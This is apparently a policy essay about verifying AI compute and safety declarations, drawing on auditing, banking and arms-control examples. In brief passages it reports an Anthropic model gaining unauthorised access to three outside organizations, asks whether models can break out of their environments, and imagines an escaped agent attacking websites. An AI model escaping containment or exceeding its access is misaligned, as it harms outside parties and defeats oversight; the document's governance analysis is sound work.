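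OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with four organizations are narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Employees need OpenAI's prior approval for substantive conversations |
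| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Access covers only the selected run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. The team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

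Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

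The ban stops Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. A monitoring system would want those results most, because outsiders can already test released models themselves. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complains that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages, where staff might mention a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time.

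Companies are more willing to be candid with evaluators than with the public, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for inviting them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, but a shared pool would need that information. A national authority could request the unredacted version of an evaluator's report under a duty of secrecy, which would largely resolve the concern about helping competitors. That concern would return if the authority forwarded the report to a government with AI companies of its own.

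### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. A factory could choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and hire someone else next time if it disliked the results.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the selected factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year,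 auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney gases, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported much more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better people.

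Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the result does not show how much each one contributed.

Repeating a fifth of the measurements may seem too little to deter a dishonest auditor, but the risk accumulates. If an auditor falsifies $n$ readings and the engineers repeat each reading with a probability of 20%, the chance that they repeat at least one false reading is

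$$1 - 0.8^n$$

This comes to 20% for one false reading, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

### How AI evaluators compare

AI evaluators come closest to the Gujarat system in how they are funded. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies they assess, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need developers' fees. But an evaluator can still depend on a company for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges criticising redactions could affect its future access. A factory owner in Gujarat could put much the same pressure on an auditor.

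Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and could choose different ones next year. Nobody assigns AI evaluators at random. Goodfire's position is particularly awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire is said to have refused.

The redactions also prevent readers from repeating the evaluators' work, and no second team has examined the same internal evidence on Anthropic's speed-up. METR took the sensible precaution of having someone review the work of a team member who had received, and declined, a job offer from Anthropic, but the reviewer also worked for METR.

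*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. After the essay appeared, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's August report, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. The objection about revocable authority has held up better, given the cancelled check on compute.

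Better conditions would not fix everything. The Gujarat engineers knew how to measure particles in a chimney, but Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Two honest teams could disagree about the same evidence, so a disagreement would not show which of them had been careless. After reviewing another Anthropic report in 2025, METR also acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them.

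Checking a declaration is much easier than judging how dangerous a model is. An auditor only has to confirm facts such as how many FLOP a run took, when it began, or how the developer divided its chips that month. A national authority could pay auditors from a levy on developers, assign the auditors at random, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the checks. The auditors could compare the developer's logs with its cloud provider's bills, which would make it riskier for the developer to invent logs. The main difficulty would be finding enough qualified people without ties to the few companies they would audit.

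Small organizations are also attractive targets for hackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending. Having evaluators work on company premises and devices reduces this risk, but it also gives the company more control over what they see and possibly a record of what they looked at.

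### Whistleblowers

Evaluators examine what they and the company have agreed on, whereas an employee may come across a false declaration by accident. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, 7%. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries.

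Those percentages include only frauds that somebody discovered. In later work, the same researchers estimated that about two thirds of corporate frauds are never discovered. They also found that in 82% of the cases where they could identify the employee who blew the whistle, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

California's SB 53 tries to reduce the risk to employees who speak up. Developers may not punish certain employees for disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not use contracts to prevent such disclosures. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would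 have acted the same way without the disclosure.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training cluster might know that a FLOP count was false but could still fall outside this protection. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation, but the state does not require developers to declare their compute, so there may be no violation to report.

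EU protection is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they reasonably believed their information was true. The AI Office's reporting tool, which opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous messages in any official EU language and lets officials reply without learning who sent them.

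The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is still a bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or serious dangers, and let those who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. Neither the bill nor SB 53 offers whistleblowers a reward. An employee who exposes a false statement to investors may receive one from the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases.

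Employees may be afraid to speak even when the law protects them. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees, who risked losing their shares in the company, to sign agreements never to criticise it. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. In autumn 2026 it fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to the press and wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are a party to the dispute, and OpenAI may have had reasons that it has not made public, but colleagues deciding whether to talk openly to an outside evaluator don't know those reasons either.

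An employee who wanted to warn another country would have even less protection. SB 53 covers disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A worker in San Francisco who used the AI Office's tool to report an undeclared training run would be telling the authority best placed to act on it. SB 53 would not protect that disclosure, however, and the EU's directive probably could not protect a job in California.

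## How bank supervisors pool national reports

An international pool of reports on AI would require governments to give each other reports on their own leading AI companies. Bank supervisors have shared reports on their banks since 2013 through the International Data Hub in Basel, which holds confidential figures that the world's largest banks report about themselves. The Hub is part of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

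### The table that came before the Hub

In the mid-2000s many large banks adopted what they called the negative basis trade. In an example from Hsu (2023), *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, a bank bought top-rated debt that earned 0.25% a year, paid 0.15% to insure it against default, and kept the remaining 0.10%, apparently without risk. The trade did not appear in most risk reports for senior managers because its net risk seemed to be zero. But the banks were buying the insurance mainly from the same few companies.

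Examiners at the SEC, where Hsu then worked, came across the trade at about the same time as analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They made a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer. The column totals showed how much protection each insurer had sold, which no single bank could have told them.

In 2008, supervisors from several countries used the same layout to find out which banks were exposed to companies such as Lehman Brothers and AIG. The supervisors collected each bank's 20 largest exposures to other banks, other financial institutions and non-financial companies, according to Tissot and Bese Goksu's *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* (2017). The Hub took over this work in March 2013.

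### What the banks report and who sees it

In November 2009 the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, to improve the data. The FSB's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011) proposed a common template in which each bank would list its 50 largest credit exposures, divided into eight types of instrument, and the 50 institutions that provided most of its funding. The FSB also asked banks to rate the cost of each requirement from 1 to 5. The Institute of International Finance, the banks' trade association, later called complying with all the templates "a massive task".

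The FSB introduced the template in three phases, and the last took much longer than planned.

| Phase | Contents | Planned for | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest credit exposures | End of 2012 | March 2013 |
| 2 | Largest providers of funding | End of 2013 | Launched in 2014, with data due from 2015 |
| 3 | Balance sheet by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity | End of 2014 | Under way in all participating countries by the end of 2021 |

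Banks report to their home supervisor, which can compel them to answer and send examiners to inspect their books. The supervisor compiles the data and forwards it to the Hub. By 2023, Hsu said, 25 of the banks that regulators class as globally systemically important (more than 80% of them) were contributing, along with five banks that matter mainly in their own countries. The banks came from 11 jurisdictions and supplied monthly and quarterly data.

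The Hub sends its reports only to designated staff at the participating supervisors. If all those supervisors agree, selected international institutions can receive special reports that combine the figures to protect confidentiality, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Before joining, supervisors assessed one another's secrecy rules. Tissot and Bese Goksu describe the Hub as the first regular exchange between countries of supervisory data on individual institutions.

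### Two reports of one loan

Suppose bank A tells its supervisor it has lent $5 billion to bank B, which is in another country. Bank B tells its own supervisor it has borrowed $3 billion from bank A. Each report looks plausible to the supervisor who receives it, and only someone with both can see that they differ by $2 billion.

The difference may have an innocent explanation. A might have included a $2 billion credit line that B has not used, since the FSB's proposed template counted unused lines as exposures but did not list them as funding. B might have left out a subsidiary, or the banks might have used figures from different days. An official would have to question both banks, because the comparison does not show which figure is wrong.

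Missing entries are harder to interpret because each bank lists only its 50 largest sources of funding. A's absence from B's list would be an error if the smallest provider listed had lent B $1 billion, but correct if that provider had lent $6 billion.

The FSB designed the template to map risks rather than to detect false reports, but matching the two banks' reports makes lying harder. To hide the loan, both banks would have to give consistent false figures to different governments.

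### Counterparties in AI

A cloud provider and its customer could likewise each report the same rental. An American provider might report renting 50,000 H100s to a French developer for 90 days, while the developer declared only 30,000 to the European Commission. At 40% utilisation, the undeclared 20,000 could perform about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, six times the EU's threshold. The American and European authorities would notice the gap only if they compared reports.

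Chip sellers and buyers are another possible pair, but chips often pass through a server manufacturer and a cloud provider before a developer uses them, so officials would need reports from each company. The reports would also have to use the same dates, unit (such as H100-equivalents) and company identifiers. Banks needed a common identifier too, and the FSB supported creating one.

An incident that harms an outsider can also be reported from two sides, by the developer and by the victim. But there is no second party to report it when a developer moves its own chips from serving customers to training a model, or when a monitor stops an agent before it causes harm. To check the developer's reports of these events, an authority would need its own examiners. The evaluators now working inside AI companies do some of this work, but they need the company's invitation, whereas bank examiners don't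 need the bank's.

### False answers to a hypothetical question

LIBOR was an interest rate benchmark that determined payments on hundreds of trillions of dollars of loans and derivatives. Each working day, each bank on a panel of large banks estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. In 2008 the dollar panel had 16 banks, and the dollar rate was the average of the middle eight estimates.

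Traders at several banks persuaded the colleagues who submitted the estimates to adjust them in favour of the traders' positions. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low figures to look healthier than they were.

Discarding the extremes limited what one false figure could do, but it did not make lying unprofitable. If a bank moved its estimate from the middle eight to the bottom of the list, the highest of the four discarded low estimates would replace it in the average. If that estimate was 0.04 percentage points below the bank's original one, LIBOR would fall by an eighth of the difference, or 0.005 points. On a $10 billion derivatives position, that would be worth

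$$\$10 \text{ billion} \times 0.00005 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \$125{,}000$$

over three months.

For LIBOR, each bank reported the rate at which it thought it could borrow. Often there was no actual loan, so no lender could contradict a false estimate. In April 2008 a Barclays employee admitted to an analyst at the New York Fed that the bank's figures were not honest. Within two months the New York Fed had sent the Bank of England suggestions for reforming LIBOR, but regulators did not fine Barclays until June 2012.

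Pooling ten developers' estimates of the risk from their own models would not make the estimates more reliable if all ten benefited from a low figure. Regulators eventually replaced dollar LIBOR, which was based on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs, with a rate based on actual overnight loans. A reporting template for AI developers could likewise favour test results over developers' own judgements of risk.

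### Risks outside the template

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. Archegos had bet on shares in a few companies through swaps, contracts under which a bank paid Archegos if the shares rose and collected from it if they fell. The banks usually bought the shares to protect themselves, so Archegos did not appear in public filings as the owner.

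By the time Archegos collapsed, it had positions worth about $160 billion, supported by about $36 billion of its own money. Each bank knew only its own share of the total, and Archegos lied to banks that asked about the rest.

Supervisors could have seen the total in a table like the one Hsu helped make, but only if they had collected the full size of the swaps. The Hub's list of main counterparties focuses on credit exposure, which is roughly what a bank would lose, after deducting collateral, if the other side defaulted. Archegos settled its gains and losses with the banks as prices moved, so each bank's credit exposure to it probably looked modest until the shares fell. Monthly reports would also have been too slow, because the firm collapsed within days.

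An AI pool could miss a new use of compute for the same reason. If its template covered only training runs, a developer could truthfully omit a large cluster used to improve a model in a way the law did not yet count as training. The FSB's 2011 proposal included requests outside the regular template, which banks would have to answer at short notice. An AI authority would need the power to make similar requests, and other members of the pool would need a way to ask it to make them.

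### When a government does not pass reports on

No international body can make a supervisor contribute to the Hub. China does not take part in the data collection, according to the IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022). Yet five of the 29 banks on the 2024 list of globally systemically important banks were Chinese (Yicai Global, *China’s Big Five Banks Retain Spots on 2024 G-SIBs List*, 2024). The G20 relies on what the IMF and FSB call peer pressure, including a published table that grades each country's progress with traffic-light colours.

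Peer pressure sometimes gets countries to fix gaps in their reporting. In 2018 the Financial Stability Board found that China, Mexico and Saudi Arabia still had barriers to full reporting of derivatives trades or to authorities' access to the data. Mexico reported in 2020 that it had fixed the problem.

An authority that is willing to share reports may still lack the legal right to do so. Tissot and Bese Goksu point out that a bank's report can identify its counterparties, which may be companies in countries whose authorities never joined the arrangement. A cloud provider's report would likewise identify its foreign customers. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. California's law seems to have no such provision for its incident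 reports.

A government may also simply prefer secrecy. The Trump administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release around 1 August 2026, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

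In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They included the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could use a model before its release. The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality, legal privilege and a 2015 law that encourages companies to share cybersecurity information with it, partly by exempting that information from public disclosure. An AI reporting law with the same protection might lead companies to report more candidly, but it would have to explicitly allow the government to pass their reports to other states.

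Documents can be withheld from the public and still be shared with allies. The Hub also does not publish its data on individual banks, and supervisors contribute partly because of that secrecy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) treats as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Other signs suggest that the US government wants to keep its knowledge of frontier models to itself. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its findings. The letter also describes the June 2026 executive order, which calls for a classified process to assess models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency helps decide when to share those assessments with AI developers.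 The assessments would presumably be harder for a foreign government to get than for the company that built the model.

### Why AI reports are harder to share

Bank supervisors exchange data partly out of self-interest. If a large foreign bank fails, it can bring down banks at home, so every supervisor benefits from an early warning. Like AI companies, banks are important to their governments, but no government treats an ordinary list of a bank's loans as a military secret.

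Governments increasingly treat frontier models as matters of national security. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. If OpenAI declared how much compute it had, or when its next training run would finish, a rival government would learn how far behind it was.

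The benefits of sharing would also be less equal in an AI pool. The United States had only eight of the 29 banks on the 2024 list, so it learns a lot from other members of the Hub. But it has most of the frontier developers outside China, so it would give much more information about developers than it received.

Matching reports would also be a weaker check for AI. A loan between banks in different countries leaves a record with two governments, and either can expose an omission by the other. When an American developer rents chips in Texas from an American cloud provider, both reports go to the US government, which could withhold both. Taiwan might have records of the chips it exported, but those records would not necessarily show which developer used the chips.

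Governments have more reason to share incident reports. An agent that escapes from an American company can attack a website in Australia or Germany, so other countries would benefit from a warning, as they do when a foreign bank is in trouble. The victim's government would also have some evidence of its own and could notice if the developer's government left part of the attack out of its report. A pool could therefore start with incidents that cross borders and add compute later, as the Hub started with banks' largest exposures and added the full balance sheet years later.

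## Developers that no reporting duty reaches

Even if governments forwarded every report they received, the shared pool would contain nothing from developers that had no duty to report. A law can apply to a developer because of where the company has its headquarters, where it offers its models, where its chips come from, or whose data centres it rents.

| Connection | Rule that uses it | Developers it misses |
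|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The abandoned US reporting proposal of 2024 | Foreign companies |
| Market | EU AI Act | Companies that offer nothing in the EU |
| Chips | US export licences | Companies with smuggled chips or chips made elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | US rule of November 2026 on remote access | Companies that own their chips or rent from a provider outside the rule |

Reporting duties reach furthest when they depend on where a model is offered. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and, according to White & Case (2024), whether or not it charges for the model. A Chinese company that gives away a model's weights in Europe may therefore have to give the Commission the same notice as an American company that sells access.

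### Who is left out

No international AI reporting agreement exists yet, but the Chinese start-up Moonshot illustrates what would happen if China stayed out of one. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026 and released its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index. Chinese law requires Moonshot to register its public services in China, but the Chinese government need not share what it learns with anyone else. The EU could demand a notice if training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company that ignored the demand and had no assets in Europe.

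The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says that the EU AI Act exempts AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops them. The Act's *Recital 24* justifies this partly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to member states. The legal blog Verfassungsblog warns that the exemption could add to legal uncertainty. A model that a company sells to both armies and the public would still be covered. In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models exclusively for US national security agencies. No government is known to have trained a frontier model in secret, but this is not very reassuring, because a government that did so would not announce it.

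Some companies use their most capable models only internally, at least for a while, and the EU's exemption for pre-release research may cover those models. In one of the cases the AI Office is now investigating, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organizations, according to Constantin. The office has asked developers whether their models can break out of the environments they run in. If the exemption covers testing in those environments, as some lawyers argue, a company could decline to answer.

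Developers can also stay below every compute threshold and still come close to the frontier. DeepSeek reported that the base model for R1, which it released in January 2025, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That comes to

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

or about $4 \times 10^{24}$ with post-training, less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Yet R1 matched the score that the best closed model had reached only 130 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

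Some groups obtain chips through smugglers or rent them abroad through companies that hide who the real user is. Megaspeed, a Singapore business suspected of helping Chinese companies get around US export restrictions, may be an example. A reporting law might well apply to these groups, but no authority would know whom to ask for a declaration.

### About three months behind

The gap in coverage matters because developers outside it are only months behind the leading ones. Raschka measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score, 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

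The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and its lag has grown by a day each day since. Epoch AI, using a different index, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Both measures exclude unreleased models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

Suppose a reporting system covered all the leading American developers but no Chinese ones. If an American developer reported that its new model had a dangerous ability, governments might have about three months before a model outside the system caught up. Large developers in California normally send their summaries of internal risk every three months, so the warning could arrive after most of that time had passed. If the other model's weights were public, anyone with enough chips could then run it and remove its safeguards.

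Open weights help monitoring in one way, by letting outsiders test the model themselves. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights how much compute Moonshot has, when it will start its next training run, or what went wrong during the last one.

The test-ban network can detect nuclear tests by countries that have not signed the treaty. India and Pakistan have never signed it, but seismic stations in other countries recorded their tests in 1998. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists the network among the methods that are not limited to declared facilities. A reporting system, by contrast, collects information only from developers that a law covers and that choose to obey it.

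### Selling access in exchange for reports

Governments can put pressure on foreign developers by controlling something those developers want. The European Commission, for example, can now restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This leverage is strong over a company that earns a lot of money in Europe, but much weaker over one that gives its weights away, because a recall would not erase copies already downloaded. A military laboratory or a foreign company that sells only in its home country has no European sales to lose.

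Control over chip exports gives governments leverage over some of these developers too. The United States already requires identity checks on remote users as a condition of some chip exports to China. It could also require buyers to declare their clusters and large training runs. A developer in a country that had joined no agreement would then have to report if it wanted the chips. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

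The leverage weakens as buyers find other suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that stricter export controls could speed up China's own chip production. Huawei's data centre at Horinger already runs on Chinese-designed chips, which American sellers do not control. Buyers who cannot buy chips can also rent access to them through the cloud. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, three include export controls on AI chips, but only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

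Both kinds of leverage can get a developer to file a declaration, but neither ensures that the declaration is true. A developer that reports only to keep its chip supply has a strong incentive to report as little as possible.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. A country could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be hard to find, but fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Tracking chips would also spare inspectors from visiting thousands of data centres without such chips, including some that run classified government networks.

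The simplest version is a registry. Owners would record where each chip is and update the entry when they sold or moved it. Inspectors would visit and check a random sample, and cameras could watch for removals between visits. If 5% of the chips were missing, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

In a registered cluster of 100,000 chips, however, 5% is 5,000, enough for one of the hidden sites. An authority would have to check many more chips to detect smaller losses.

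Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Because nothing travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{c \times t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time for the round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and several servers in different places can narrow that down.

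Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development, concedes in its *Summary* of the same paper that current chips could not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. By the paper's estimate, more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. A tamper-proof device added to existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

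Registries would also have to cover chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, and predicts that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Many of those probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But a million is still a very large gap, since 10,000 H100s can cross the EU's threshold in a month. Even a perfect registry would only locate the chips, not show what they were computing.

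### Looking for undeclared sites

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of detecting violations by whose cooperation they need:

| Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| None from the suspected country | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| The suspected country's permission | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
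| An agreement that covers chip manufacturers | Location tracking, chips that report forbidden uses |

A country that has joined no agreement can refuse inspections, so the methods in the first row matter most. For instance, a customs office might notice that a region is importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres could use. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined government could hide purchases, power use or cooling, and suggest combining methods so that one may detect what another misses.

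Whether satellites can find a site depends heavily on its size. The table combines the site descriptions in *How to Catch a GPU* with the time each site would need to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | Time to reach the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for such a small building | 29 days |
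| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

The paper concludes that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. This is AI monitoring's closest equivalent to the test-ban network's 500-tonne floor, but it is far less certain. It rests on a single analysis in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. The paper cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the larger of those could reach California's threshold in about a month.

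*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, and gives more weight to information from people who work on the AI. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Any of them might talk to a journalist, an inspector or a foreign spy. However, a military programme could choose discreet staff and watch them closely, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

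Intelligence agencies may be the best source on programmes like that. According to the same paper, the IAEA often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that receives such a tip usually cannot check it, because the agency will not reveal its source. Smaller countries would have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other and to report honestly what they saw.

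An inspection could establish whether a suspicious building contained AI chips. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request one at short notice. Both treaties cover only countries that agreed to admit inspectors. If a member turned inspectors away, others would have good reason to suspect it, but a country outside the agreement could refuse without breaking any promise.

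### Whether to start without everyone

Some people would begin with whichever countries and companies are willing, assuming that a few developers have most of the frontier compute and that the leaders' reports are useful even if others stay out. Both assumptions have decent evidence. The bank supervisors' data hub works without China, and the test-ban network has detected explosions for decades under a treaty that is still not in force. Raschka's figures suggest that other developers will have in a few months what the leaders report today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues for watching the frontier, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

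A more ambitious version of this view is that one country might be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) suggests that the United States could control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. This is hard to rely on when the lead is three months.

The opposing view is that partial coverage puts companies that report at a disadvantage. They bear a burden that their competitors elsewhere do not, and development may shift to companies that nobody is watching. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes this concern seriously. If one country makes its developers take precautions and another does not, the first may weaken its own industry and still face the same danger. The paper also describes lawmakers in the United States and China backing away from stricter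 AI rules for fear of falling behind. This is good evidence that politicians believe the argument, but it does not show that reporting makes a country lose its lead.

The strength of the objection depends on what the duty requires. Developers already track their training compute, so sending an authority the total and the dates would take little work and need not delay anything. A rule that delayed every release by two weeks would use up about 15% of a 93-day lead, and a three-month delay would use up nearly all of it. The objection is therefore strong against burdensome safety duties that apply to only some competitors, but not against a short declaration.

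The risk of leaks is a better reason for companies to worry about reporting first. If a declaration leaked, competitors outside the system would learn something valuable without disclosing anything themselves. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping technical details out of the shared pool of declarations and giving access only to countries that contribute. Limiting access would also give other countries a reason to join, though it probably wouldn't persuade a government with a secret programme.

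On this evidence, it makes sense to start with short declarations from willing countries and add expensive duties as coverage grows. But governments could mistake a partial picture for a complete one. Pooled reports from five American companies could show little change over a quarter while a sixth developer elsewhere overtook them all. Every summary of the pooled reports should therefore list the major developers that did not report and estimate the reporting developers' share of the world's AI compute.
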